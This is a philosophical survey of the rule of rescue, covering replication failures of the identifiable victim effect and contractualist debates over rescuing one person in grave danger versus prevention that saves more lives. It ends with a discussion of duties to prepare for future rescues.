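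*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein 2003) reports a laboratory study and a field study in which donors learned no personal details about the victims. In the laboratory, participants could compensate others who lost money by chance. They gave more when the losers had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come. In the field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit. Sympathy for a face or a story cannot explain these results. But the design does not quite isolate the effect of knowing who the victim is, because before the draw several people share the risk of loss, and after it the loss falls wholly on one.

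Other studies compare giving to a described person with giving in response to statistics about many people. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more to an identified victim than to statistical victims, and that teaching them about this discrepancy made them give less to the identified victim and no more to the others. This would discourage philosophers who hope that argument will make people more generous to unidentified victims.

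Later evidence makes the effect look small at best. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in what people do. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 work and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure and gives the effect size as zero. The 95% interval around that estimate allows identification to explain at most 0.3% of the variation in giving, so the result is compatible with an effect as small as the meta-analysis average but rules out anything more than a tiny one.

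*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online replication, with 2,003 Americans, of another well-known experiment. In the original, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found the effect only for a single victim. The replication found no difference in willingness to contribute between one identified victim and one unidentified victim.

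People did donate to Jessica McClure, and these failures do not show that voters would let a minister abandon trapped miners. Online participants who read a short appeal may care less than people who follow a rescue on the news for days. But the failures weaken a common argument for the moral importance of identity, whose premise is that nearly everybody responds to it. They also weaken debunking arguments, since there may be less bias to explain away. Żuradzki adds that he knows of no experiment that distinguishes between victims whose identity is merely unknown and victims whose identity is undetermined. That difference matters for the most careful philosophical defence of favouring known victims.

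### When there is no fact about who would have lived

Sometimes nobody knows beforehand whom a danger will kill, but the victim's identity becomes clear afterwards. In other cases, an act saves particular people, but nobody will ever find out who they were. There may also be cases in which there is no fact about exactly whom an act saved. Żuradzki thinks it reasonable to suppose that mass vaccination is one, presumably because the deaths it prevented would have depended on infections that never happened.

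In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, the MIT philosopher Caspar Hare (2012) begins with ordinary ways of wronging people, such as feeding them contaminated meat or ignoring their SOS. On his web page, he describes the paper's question as whether people who do not give to charity can take consolation in the thought that nobody is worse off for it. For example, malaria might kill hundreds of children a year in one district, and a person who did not give might have paid for enough bed nets to prevent one more death.

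1. I wrong a person by not helping her only if she is worse off than she would have been with my help.
2. If I had given, one fewer child would have died, but nothing settles which child that would have been.
3. So of no child who died is it true that my gift would have saved her.
4. So I wronged no child by keeping my money.

A passer-by who leaves a child in the pond has no such consolation, because that child would have lived.

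Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that I wronged nobody, and an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. The first step is also doubtful. Imagine ten people struggling in a harbour with five lifejackets floating among them. A man on the quay has a sixth but cannot be bothered to throw it, so five people drown instead of four. Nothing settles which of the five he would have saved. Yet he behaved as badly as the passer-by at the pond, and each of the five could have complained that he denied her a chance to live. This is a case of rescue from present danger, so the puzzle about statistical victims is not confined to prevention.

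Hare also offers two principles that favour known victims when other things are equal. As Żuradzki reports them, we should concentrate good effects on one person rather than spread smaller ones over several, and we should spread bad effects rather than concentrate them. Suppose Alice and one of her four friends will die without help, and you can save either Alice or whichever friend is in danger. Saving Alice is very good for her. Saving the friend raises each friend's chance of survival from three in four to certainty, which is only quite good for each. Either choice is very bad for one person, so the principles favour saving Alice.

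Hare does not say that chances of survival are valuable in themselves. He points out that someone who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of living. His principles depend on there being no fact about which friend the alternative would save. If, say, Dorothea has already swallowed a slow poison and nobody has noticed, the alternative is very good for her, and Alice's advantage disappears.

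The difficulty is that if you save Alice, one of the friends dies, and by then everyone can see who it is. If it is Dorothea, she has lost as much as Alice would have, and the other choice would have kept her alive. Her family would find it strange to hear that her claim was weaker because, had you saved her, there would have been no fact about whether she was the one you saved. Otsuka's principle in *Risking Life and Limb* fits their reaction. He would discount a complaint about harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, not by the chance that any particular person will. On his view, we still have the same reason to prevent the greater harm when there is no fact about who the victim would be.

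Even someone who accepts Hare's principles could not use them to defend much of what health services do. The principles apply when other things are equal, as in a choice between saving one life and saving another. They do not specify how many statistical lives outweigh a known one.

### Empathy, solidarity and the charge of discrimination

Michael Slote, who bases ethics on caring, argues in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) that acts are wrong when they show a lack of fully developed empathy. He thinks that leaving trapped miners to die in order to buy safety equipment, which would save more miners later, would show such a lack. The qualification "fully developed" matters because ordinary empathy is unreliable. In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Verweij (2015) notes that people sympathise more easily with a nice-looking mother of two than with a plain, unemployed patient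 who has few friends. Slote can call this empathy immature because both patients matter equally. But next year's miners matter too, so we could equally say that someone who feels nothing for them has immature empathy. The recent replications also suggest that empathy may not favour identified victims as reliably as Slote's view requires.

Verweij thinks sympathy is worth sustaining but cannot by itself justify a policy. He also considers whether contractualism can justify the rule of rescue, which looks promising because the theory does not add up small objections. If we judge ex ante, by each person's risk before the outcome is known, no healthy person has as strong an objection as a patient who will die without treatment, so we should treat the patient. If we judge ex post, by the harm people in fact suffer, those who die for lack of prevention lose as much as the patient, and there are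 more of them. Scanlon allows the number of people to break ties between equally strong objections, so we should choose prevention. A contractualist who defends the rule of rescue must therefore explain why only the ex ante view counts, and Verweij finds no good explanation within the theory.

Verweij's own defence appeals to solidarity. In 2010, 33 miners were trapped 700 metres down in the Chilean mine at Copiapó. All of them were brought out in a rescue that took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million. Verweij asks whether Chile should have spent the money on safer mines if only three men had been trapped. He thinks that abandoning them would have denied the importance of a community standing together against disaster. Beyond the thought that any miner might need rescuing one day, he argues that a mining village treats a threat to some of its members as a threat to itself,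 and that people give meaning to living together by sharing the burden.

This defence accounts for something that counting lives leaves out, but it depends on the victim belonging to the community. In 1997 the Australian government paid for the rescue of Tony Bullimore, a British yachtsman whose boat had capsized in the Southern Ocean. He belonged to no Australian community, but few people would say that this gave Australia less reason to save him. Solidarity can also support prevention. A village that campaigns for years to make its mine safe shows solidarity too, even if the campaign gets little publicity. Verweij accepts other limits. He does not want a patient's survival to depend on whether her neighbours think she is one of them, and he concludes that solidarity cannot justify the rule of rescue in allocating scarce medical resources.

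McKie and Richardson describe a related utilitarian defence, which holds that rescues make people happier by strengthening their belief that their community values life highly. They object that it is unfair to treat some people better because they are identifiable, since identifiability is not morally relevant. Others go further and argue that the rule of rescue discriminates against statistical lives.

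Defenders of the rule can reply that this charge treats a statistical life as if it were a rejected applicant. A hospital that pays for a man's dialysis turns nobody away in his favour. Some people will later die whom an anti-smoking campaign might have saved, but the important question is which features of those deaths we can attribute to the person who chose, given her situation. She faced a patient who needed treatment, and no smoker was also asking her for help. On this view, treating the patient is an inefficient way to produce health, but it is not irrational or discriminatory.

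The reply is right that statistical victims are not a group that suffers prejudice, since the man on dialysis may once have been a smoker whom a campaign could have reached. But the reply works much better for a doctor at a bedside than for a minister who sets next year's budget. A council that leaves a dangerous beach without lifeguards in August is responsible for the drownings there, even though nobody could have named the swimmers in June. If we can attribute those deaths to the council, we can attribute deaths from an underfunded campaign to a minister who knew what the campaign would achieve. She may still have good reasons for her choice, but the fact that she has not met the victims does not justify it.

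### What officials should do about a known patient

Sinclair uses a case from the National Health Service to test whether a victim's identity matters. Panels of officials decide whether to fund treatment for unusual patients, some of whom attend in person. Suppose a panel approves a drug for one of them. A week later, the service adopts its normal cost limit for that type of case and refuses the same drug to a clinically identical patient. If he asked why, nobody would accept the answer that officials had met the other patient but not him.

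Favouring known victims would also give a reason against detecting risk early. Sinclair reports an objection from Bettina Schöne-Seifert that if people have priority only when others know them to be at high risk, a health service should not screen people and treat them cheaply, but should wait until they fall ill, when treatment costs more and works less well. Sinclair replies that we should care about the people who are in fact at high risk, whether or not anyone has found them, and that screening is how we find them. The reply is sensible, but it abandons the idea that victims have priority because they are known.

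He suggests that people who want to rescue others at great cost may be responding to other things. Without help, the victims will often die younger than most people. They may also die suddenly, with no time to put their affairs in order or say goodbye, which would explain why we want to save even elderly miners. However, people killed by a flood that a barrier would have stopped also die suddenly, and many die young.

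Rulli and Millum treat identifiability as no more than salience, and they conclude that the rule of rescue is indefensible as a moral principle. They would replace it with a duty of easy rescue that institutions owe to everyone in their care. This duty gives priority to people in great need, but only up to some limit on cost, since an institution also has obligations to its other members. It lets people share the burden, as taxpayers do when they fund a fire brigade.

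Their proposal explains why refusing to count costs can be admirable in one role and a mistake in another. Firefighters should not have to check a budget before answering a call, because society has already decided how many fire engines to buy. Similarly, Oregon may have been justified in refusing to pay for bone marrow transplants, while a doctor with a patient like Coby Howard may have been justified in pleading for one. The doctor's duty comes from her role, and she would have the same duty even if the child had never appeared on television.

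One difference between Coby Howard and most of the people whom Oregon's reform would cover is that he was almost certain to die without treatment, while each of them faced only a small chance of dying for lack of insurance. This difference would have existed even if nobody had known his name.

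## One person in great danger against many in slight danger

Deontologists who put rescue before prevention can argue more strongly from the difference in risk than from nearness, imminence or a familiar name. Coby Howard faced near-certain death, while Oregon's uninsured each faced a small risk. These deontologists weigh people's claims one at a time. Someone in grave peril will probably die without rescue, but someone at slight risk will probably be unharmed even without the preventive measure. So the person in peril seems to have a stronger claim than any one of the others, however many there are.

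### Comparing claims in pairs

Suppose you can either save Ann from a fatal illness or cure some number of strangers of a mild headache. If you add up the benefits, enough headaches will outweigh Ann's life, which most people find absurd. Many non-consequentialists avoid this result by pairwise comparison, which sets Ann's claim against each headache sufferer's claim in turn. Ann's claim is stronger every time, so you should save her whether there are ten sufferers or ten billion. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, calls this the standard non-consequentialist solution. Its rationale is that nobody suffers a sum of headaches. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on two people in a room with equally intense toothaches. One can say that the room contains twice as much pain, but neither person feels twice as much.

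Few people apply the method without exceptions. Most think it right to prevent a million people from becoming paraplegic rather than save one person's life, although no one in the million stands to lose as much as the person who would die. Scanlon rejects adding up claims but uses numbers to break ties. If you can save either one person or two others, he thinks you should save the two, because otherwise the second could complain that you had treated him as if he were not there.

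The research organisation Rethink Priorities extends this argument. If you must choose between saving Nora's life and saving one other person from paraplegia, you should save Nora. If a second person would also become paraplegic, you must take him into account somehow, perhaps by holding a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. If you keep adding people, you eventually have to save the large group. Adding people who would get papercuts has no such effect, because a papercut is too trivial to count against a death. Whether pairwise comparison supports rescue over prevention may therefore depend on whether a slight risk of death is more like a papercut or more like paraplegia.

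### Scanlon's Rescue Principle

Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires people to make a slight or even moderate sacrifice when doing so would prevent something very bad. Scanlon justifies it by comparing the helper's objections with the victim's. A drowning child has a far stronger objection to a rule that lets passers-by keep their clothes dry than any passer-by has to a rule that makes them wade in.

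As Miller's objection implies, the principle covers prevention as fully as rescue, so it requires the engineer to close the valve and Ines to seal the dam. It also doesn't determine whom to help when you can either rescue one person from danger or lower the risks many people face, since something very bad will happen either way.

To derive a priority for rescue, a contractualist has to add that a person's objection weakens as her chance of harm falls. Scanlon originally denied this, and Żuradzki quotes his instruction to weigh the burdens a principle imposes on those who bear them, "leaving aside the likelihood" that any given person will be among them. On this view, someone who will die because a government did not buy a vaccine can object as strongly as the drowning child.

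### Five tablets

Norman Daniels thinks likelihood does matter. In his example, as Kelleher reports it, we have five tablets of a medicine. Alice will die unless she gets all five. Each of five other people has a one-in-five chance of dying of the same disease, and one tablet each would remove the risk. We can expect to save one life either way, but Daniels believes we have a stronger obligation to Alice because she is worse off than any of the others. He acknowledges that many people do not share this intuition. He thinks they may come to share it if Alice needs 1,000 tablets that could otherwise remove a one-in-a-thousand risk from each of 1,000 people. He seems to hold this view even if it is certain that one of the thousand will die without the tablets.

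In Kelleher's variant, more lives are at stake among the many. We can either cure Alice or vaccinate a million people, each of whom has a five-in-a-million chance of dying. The table gives the arithmetic, assuming that the strength of a person's claim to escape a risk of death is proportional to the size of the risk.

| Choice | Risk to each of the others | Expected deaths among them | Alice's claim compared with any one of theirs |
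|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tablets | 1 in 5 | 5 × 1/5 = 1 | 5 times as strong |
| 1,000 pills | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 | 1,000 times as strong |
| A million vaccinations | 5 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × 5/1,000,000 = 5 | 200,000 times as strong |

Pairwise comparison favours Alice in every row, and by the widest margin in the last. Daniels disagrees about the last row. He suggests that the concentration of risk may be so weak a factor that it only breaks ties between equal numbers of deaths, and so we should vaccinate the million. Kelleher objects that Daniels has no theory to support this combination of verdicts. If Alice's claim is decisive when one other person will die, we need to know why it isn't when five will, since no individual in the other group has a stronger claim than before.

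Daniels could answer that nearly every non-consequentialist uses pairwise comparison only in some cases, but the usual reason for making exceptions doesn't help him. Numbers count in the paraplegia case because each of the million stands to suffer a grave harm. In Kelleher's variant each of the million faces a far smaller risk than Daniels's five did, so if the size of each claim determined whether numbers count, numbers should count less here than in Daniels's case. People who favour the vaccine seem to be responding to the five deaths.

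### Is the future victim as real as the present one?

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who have written about how poor countries should divide money between AIDS treatment and prevention, think Daniels misjudges the claims. They accept that a patient now ill with AIDS arouses more compassion than someone with a slight chance of infection. But in a large population, many people will get AIDS if nobody pays for prevention, and each of them will be as real as the patient who is ill now.

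On this view, Alice in the five-tablet case faces one person whose claim equals hers, so we could fairly toss a coin. In the million-person case she faces five such people, so we should vaccinate. Unlike Daniels, Brock and Wikler can reach the verdict that most people want while using only pairwise comparison.

Kelleher rejects their account because it makes the strength of a claim depend on what will in fact happen. Suppose Alice has a 99 per cent chance of dying and someone else has a headache. You treat the headache, and Alice survives by a fluke. According to Brock and Wikler, you did not wrong Alice, because she turned out not to need your help and so had no claim to it. Kelleher thinks that you obviously did wrong her. He also imagines a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the next hour, where the outcome is truly random. Brock and Wikler must say that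 there were no claims to help, one very strong claim, or several, depending on how many people die. Yet everyone's situation at the start of the hour is the same in all these outcomes.

These objections to what Brock and Wikler wrote are sound, but they do not rule out a similar view. Otsuka would discount a complaint by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm. Alice's complaint then keeps 99 per cent of its full strength whether or not she is lucky, and easily outweighs the complaint about the headache. Before the hour begins, the chance that at least one of the million people will die is already fixed at about 63 per cent, so the complaint on behalf of whoever fares worst has about 63 per cent of the strength of a complaint against certain death.

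The amended view gives Alice a slight advantage over the five. If their risks are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them would have died without the tablets. Certain death therefore counts for somewhat more than an expected death that may not occur, even for someone who thinks future victims matter as much as present ones.

Kelleher's own view starts from a different example. A retreating enemy has left two automated firing squads running. One is certain to kill a lone prisoner. The other will kill one of a thousand prisoners, picked by a random number generator. There is time to stop only one squad. Kelleher can see no moral reason to prefer either, although the lone prisoner faces a thousand times the risk of any of the others. He infers that pairwise comparison does not govern choices between risks of death. If it fails when each choice would save one life,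 it certainly fails when one choice would save more.

He says he is unsure how far to trust this intuition. But his example isolates the concentration of risk better than Daniels's does, because both squads will fire soon and all the prisoners are in plain view. A reader who still feels drawn to the lone prisoner can test that preference by supposing that the second squad will shoot two of the thousand. I expect few people would then save the lone prisoner, even though his risk is still 500 times as great as anyone else's.

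### A rescue party of a hundred thousand

Tony Hope, a professor of medical ethics at Oxford, considered six reasons for spending more to save identifiable patients and rejected them all. He thought the strongest was that treatment usually greatly improves one person's chance of survival, while prevention slightly improves the chances of each of many people.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why lowering everybody's risk a little can save many lives. Most people face a middling risk of, say, heart disease, and because there are so many of them, they account for more deaths than the few at high risk. Kelleher imagines 300 million people, each with a two-in-ten-million chance of dying from a disease. Halving the risk would prevent 30 deaths. But each person's risk would fall by only one in ten million, about the risk an average American runs on an average car trip. Someone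 who will run that risk to buy a cupcake could reasonably forgo the reduction to help save a dying stranger. If everyone would do so, a health service may seem justified in funding the stranger's treatment instead of the prevention.

Hope tests this reasoning with the case of a trapped miner. Any of several rescue parties could reach him, and the larger the party, the safer it is for each rescuer. The table shows the risks Hope assumes and the number of deaths they imply.

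| Rescuers | Risk of death to each | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Anyone willing to help has a selfish reason to prefer the largest party, but that party will lose about ten people to save one. Hope concludes that the size of each person's risk is a poor guide to policy. He compares a health service that spends more per year of life gained on dialysis than on statins, which lower cholesterol, to an officer who organises the largest party. In effect, the service volunteers people who would have benefited from statins for a party to rescue the dialysis patients.

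One of Kelleher's three criticisms is that Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, whereas people who go without statins keep a risk they already had. Common morality distinguishes between harming people and failing to help them, and readers who recoil from the officer may be reacting to the harm. Kelleher grants that this may matter little, since trading ten lives for one looks foolish either way. The real case is worse in one respect, because nobody asks the people who miss out on statins, whereas the rescuers agree to go.

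Kelleher also objects that Hope treats the badness of death as the only reason to save the miner. In the film *Saving Private Ryan*, General Marshall sends soldiers to bring home a man whose three brothers have died in the war, so that their mother will not lose a fourth son. Kelleher does not endorse the order, but if she has a strong claim against losing a fourth, the mission might be justified even if it loses more lives than it saves. Her claim would come from what the family has already suffered. Most trapped miners and dialysis patients have no such claim, and some people who would benefit from prevention do.

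His remaining criticism is that about ten of Hope's rescuers are bound to die, whereas many people who could take statins can achieve the same small reduction in risk through diet and exercise. If a vaccine protected people in car crashes only when they weren't wearing seatbelts, few would want a government to buy it rather than cure a fatal genetic disease, since people can already wear seatbelts. But Kelleher thinks this argument fails in practice. Many patients who now need treatment could once have lowered their own risk, so the argument would also weaken their claim to treatment. It is also not unreasonable for an individual to ignore a tiny risk, even though many people die as a result. And officials would have to decide who is to blame for being ill, often hastily. He ultimately agrees with Hope that prevention should come first when it saves more lives.

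### Three vaccines

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) gives the fullest contractualist defence of favouring people in great danger. He argues that contractualists should judge an act ex ante, by how it changes each person's prospects, rather than ex post, by the strongest complaint anyone will have in the outcomes it may bring about. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998, but Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his mind and credits an early version of Frick's article.

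In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, and the risks are independent.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot work for 1,000 children, whom we can already name.

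On both views, we should choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because a child whom we knowingly leave to die has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. The views differ on Vaccine 2. If we use it, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one is practically certain to. On the ex post view, Vaccine 2 is therefore much like Vaccine 3, and we should choose Vaccine 1.

Frick answers that we should ask what we would choose for one child if we cared only about her. Rüger illustrates this by scoring a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true of every child, so if we choose Vaccine 2 we can tell each of them, including those who die, that we did what was best for her given what we knew. If we chose Vaccine 1, we could not say this to the children left with a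 paralysed leg.

The main objection to the ex post view is that it would have us disable a million children to prevent about a thousand deaths, although each child's parents would choose the other vaccine. That is an embarrassing result for a theory that requires us to justify our acts to each person. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist may also appeal to the overall loss of wellbeing from a million paralysed legs. This gives a more sensible verdict, but it requires adding up losses across people, which contractualists had hoped to avoid.

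### Why the ex ante view favours rescue

Frick then applies his view to a case like Hope's. A miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on mine safety would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of the 100 others who will work there. We can therefore expect the safety work to save two lives and the rescue to save only one.

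If we had to choose between saving Jones and lowering a single colleague's risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, we should clearly save Jones. Each of the hundred has the same claim as that colleague, so none has a stronger claim than Jones. If we may not add their claims together, we must rescue him. Frick says that ex post contractualists would let Jones die, because two miners will have complaints as strong as his and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties.

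Rüger thinks this is too hasty. The safety work would prevent two deaths only on average. The chance that it would prevent at least two is about 60 per cent, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account before abandoning a man who is certain to die.

Frick makes the same kind of argument about AIDS in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, a chapter that responds to Brock and Wikler. They argue that because all lives have equal worth, nothing could justify giving priority to identified patients over the people whom prevention would save. Frick accepts that the lives are equal in worth but denies that the conclusion follows. As in the case for saving Jones, his reason is that the patient without antiretroviral drugs faces death, while each potential beneficiary of prevention faces a small risk. Early treatment has also been found to make patients less likely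 to infect others, but Frick argues that this does not remove the conflict. A health service short of money still has to decide whether to give the drugs first to those who need them most or to those whose treatment would prevent the most infections.

Frick recognises a limit to his view. If 1,000 other miners would benefit from the safety work, rescuing Jones instead would lead to about twenty deaths, and Frick says that his theory "goes too far" in requiring the rescue. He therefore allows the much greater loss of life to outweigh Jones's claim, as a consideration from outside contractualism. Rüger complains that this is ad hoc, and that the theory explains little if its defenders can set it aside whenever it gives the wrong answer. The exception also matters a great deal for prevention, because campaigns against smoking or infection often save many more lives than treatment does for the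 same money, and in those cases Frick would let the greater number of lives saved decide.

The strict view excuses individuals as well as governments. Suppose that instead of a cracked dam, Ines finds a fault in a water main that supplies a million people. The fault gives each of them a five-in-a-million chance of a fatal infection next year. She can mend it in a day, and nobody else ever will. If she doesn't, about five people will probably die. But each person's risk is no greater than that of fifty average car trips, which many commuters take in a month or two, and losing a day's work may well be a bigger burden. If she has to justify her choice only to each person separately, based on that person's prospects, she is permitted to leave the main as it is. That is very hard to believe if she would have to spend the same day saving the villagers below the dam.

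### When ignorance changes the answer

The main objection to the ex ante view is that it can permit a policy only because we do not know who would die. Rüger modifies Vaccine 3 so that we have tested every child and found the thousand for whom the vaccine will not work, but a computer failure has erased their names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed. So the ex ante view permits a vaccine that it forbade before the failure, although the same children would die.

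In a more dramatic case, a villain holds 26 hostages. Zeta is in a box of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are in boxes of thick glass. You can choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other boxes, which will leave the others alive but slightly disfigured. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. A contractualist tells you to spare Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If death scores 0, slight disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage's expected score is about 9.52 if the villain fires at the thick boxes and about 9.62 if he fires at the weak one. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger finds this an odd result for a theory that does not let many small harms outweigh a death.

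Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to repair the ex ante view by distinguishing what we do not know from what is not yet settled. We may not know who is in the weak box, but that person already exists and will certainly die if the villain fires at it. Steuwer therefore gives her an undiscounted complaint, which removes the problem of the opaque boxes. Suppose instead that a roulette wheel will pick one of 40 million Californians at random and kill that person, and that we can prevent this only by causing a man in Florida to lose a leg. Who would die is not yet settled, so Steuwer permits us to let the wheel spin. Otsuka, who devised the example, thinks we should still choose the lost leg. He seems to be right, because one person will die if we do nothing, whether or not the victim is already settled. It would also be strange if a health minister had to find out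 whether cancer strikes by genuine chance before deciding how much screening to buy.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why people harmed by a useful but risky practice should receive reasonable compensation. On this view, nobody has a complaint against a practice that was in everyone's interest beforehand. Yet few people think that a family whose child dies from a recommended vaccine should get nothing.

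### How much weight concentrated risk can bear

Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, offers a way to favour Jones without refusing to add up benefits across people. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Stefánsson similarly holds that raising someone's chance of survival from zero to a half does more moral good than raising it from a half to certainty. This explains why we should toss a coin when two patients need the same kidney, and why Jones, who has no chance without a rescue, takes priority over colleagues who will probably live anyway. Stefánsson presents this as one moral reason, which others can outweigh.

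If, purely for illustration, the moral value of a chance of survival is its square root, then rescuing Jones raises the value of his chance from 0 to 1. Cutting a colleague's risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent raises the value of hers by about 0.01, so the safety work for all hundred is worth about 1.01, almost the same as the rescue. In Daniels's case, giving the five tablets to Alice is worth 1 and giving them to the others is worth about 0.53, so we should treat her. In Kelleher's variant, the million vaccinations are worth about 2.5, so we should vaccinate. With 1,000 miners, the safety work is worth about 10, so we should choose it over rescuing Jones, as Frick thinks. Unlike Frick, Stefánsson needs no outside principle to reach that verdict.

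Under the same formula, we should save Kelleher's lone prisoner, since the random squad's thousand prisoners together gain only about 0.5. Anyone who agrees with Kelleher that either choice is acceptable must give concentrated risk less weight than the formula does, or none. Stefánsson allows that extra chances may become more valuable again when a person is already very close to certain survival, which could reduce or remove the lone prisoner's advantage. The square root is arbitrary, and a steeper curve would give concentrated risk more weight. But few people would accept a curve steep enough to make Jones outweigh twenty other miners.

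The argument from concentrated risk therefore supports breaking ties in favor of people in greater danger, and perhaps accepting a modest loss of expected lives to help them. It does not show that a duty to rescue comes before prevention that would save many more people. It also does not single out rescue, because danger can be concentrated on people it will not reach for years. The two hundred villagers below Ines's dam are as certain to die without her help as Jones is, but helping them would be prevention. The thousand prisoners at their posts are in immediate danger, but each will almost certainly live. If concentration strengthens a claim, each villager has a stronger claim than any of the prisoners.

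Giving weight to concentrated risk may also lead to different answers at different times. Before the accident, all 101 miners are at work, and nobody knows which of them will be trapped. Suppose they must decide now whether the company will spend its money on a rescue or on the safety work. Each has one chance in 101 of being saved by a rescue and about two chances in 101 of being saved by the safety work. So every one of them, including Jones, has reason to choose safety, and ex ante contractualism supports that choice. Once Jones is underground, the same theory requires the company to break its promise and rescue him. If the company could have foreseen the accident, it would have to justify this reversal to the other hundred miners.

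## Whether a duty to rescue requires preparation and prevention

Before the accident, all 101 miners, including Jones, would rather have safer tunnels than a fund for rescues. Once Jones is trapped underground, most people think the company must try to bring him out, which it cannot do without a drill. It seems the company should have bought a drill before anyone was in danger. If so, the duty to rescue includes a duty to prepare, and a deontologist could derive duties about the future from a duty that almost everyone accepts, without Singer's general principle about preventing harm.

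Suppose Nadia lives alone beside a lake that travellers cross on foot when it freezes. Nearly every winter one of them falls through the ice near her house, and a long rope would be enough to pull him out. She has no rope. The only shop that sells one, for £20, closes from November to April, as does the road. In October someone could argue with her as follows.

1. This winter a traveller will fall through the ice, and Nadia will have a duty to rescue him.
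2. She can fulfil that duty only by buying a rope now.
3. Anyone who has a duty has a reason, about as strong as the duty, to take the steps without which she cannot fulfil it.
4. So Nadia has a strong reason to buy the rope now, though nobody is in danger.

Nadia should obviously buy the rope, but it is less clear that this argument explains why.

### Before anyone is in danger

The first two premises are hard to combine. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If Nadia buys no rope, she will be unable to pull the traveller out in January, so she will have no duty to do it and the first premise will be false. She would escape the duty, without ever breaching it, by staying at home in October.

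Nobody would accept that excuse. Miller already rejects it in the case of a man who handcuffs himself to a tree to avoid a rescue, and in a note to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* he suggests that we may owe it to others not to disable ourselves so badly that we could never rescue anyone. That duty would hold long before anyone needed help. Similarly, a borrower who gambles away on Monday the money he must repay on Friday wrongs the lender, even though he cannot pay on Friday. But the borrower has had dealings with the lender, whereas Nadia's traveller may not yet have decided to make his journey.

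Even so, a duty can bind before the person it protects is in peril. Someone who digs a hole in a highway must light it before any carriage comes near. That is a duty not to harm, but some duties to help also bind early. Expectant parents must find somewhere warm for the baby to sleep before it is born, and Ines must seal the dam ten years before it would burst. In each case the duty rests on a need that somebody will foreseeably have. Nadia's reason to buy the rope is that a traveller will drown without it, and she has that reason in October whether or not she will have a duty in January.

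This repair is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Miller does, that the duty to rescue comes from a direct encounter. On his view, the traveller's future need gives Nadia a reason to prepare in October, but not yet a duty. By the time she encounters him, he has fallen through the ice and she can do nothing. So she never breaches a duty to rescue, even though she knew all along that a man would drown in front of her house if she didn't have a £20 rope.

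### Ropes and flags

Nadia can be nearly sure that somebody will fall in, but most people never meet an emergency in which they alone can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a first-aid course takes eight hours and gives an ordinary person one chance in 200 of saving a life she could not otherwise have saved. On average, people would then train for 1,600 hours, about forty working weeks, for each life saved. Few people think a passer-by must give up forty weeks to save a stranger. For swimming teachers with a one in ten chance, the average would be eighty hours, or two weeks, which many people would think well worth demanding.

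Eight hours of preparation may still seem too little to complain about, but the same reasoning would apply to a course in mountain rescue, a defibrillator for the hall and a hundred other precautions, each a small burden and unlikely to be of use. The burden of preparing also adds to the burden of the rescue itself. If morality requires only a modest sacrifice for a stranger, it can't require a large sacrifice in preparation as well as a modest one during the rescue.

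The second premise is often false too, because there is usually another way to help. Someone who has never taken a first-aid course can still call an ambulance. When any of several kinds of preparation would be enough, a person has reason to choose one, with some latitude about which.

The argument has a larger gap when it comes to prevention. Suppose that for the same £20 Nadia could buy red flags and mark the thin ice so that nobody falls in. The flags aren't a means of fulfilling a duty to rescue, because if they work, she will never have one. Taken strictly, the argument supports buying the rope but not the flags. That cannot be right, since every traveller would rather stay dry than be rescued from freezing water. The rope is worth buying because it protects the traveller's life, and the flags protect it better. A strict duty to rescue therefore doesn't imply a duty to prevent, but any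 explanation of why Nadia must buy the rope also applies to the flags.

### Keeping away from the water

Chiara Cordelli's *Prospective Duties and the Demands of Beneficence* (2018) gives the fullest defence of duties to prepare. A prospective duty binds a person before the occasion for helping arises. Miller cites her extended argument that people have a responsibility to learn basic skills such as first aid. He allows that she may be right, but does not accept that anyone must go where they are likely to have to carry out a rescue.

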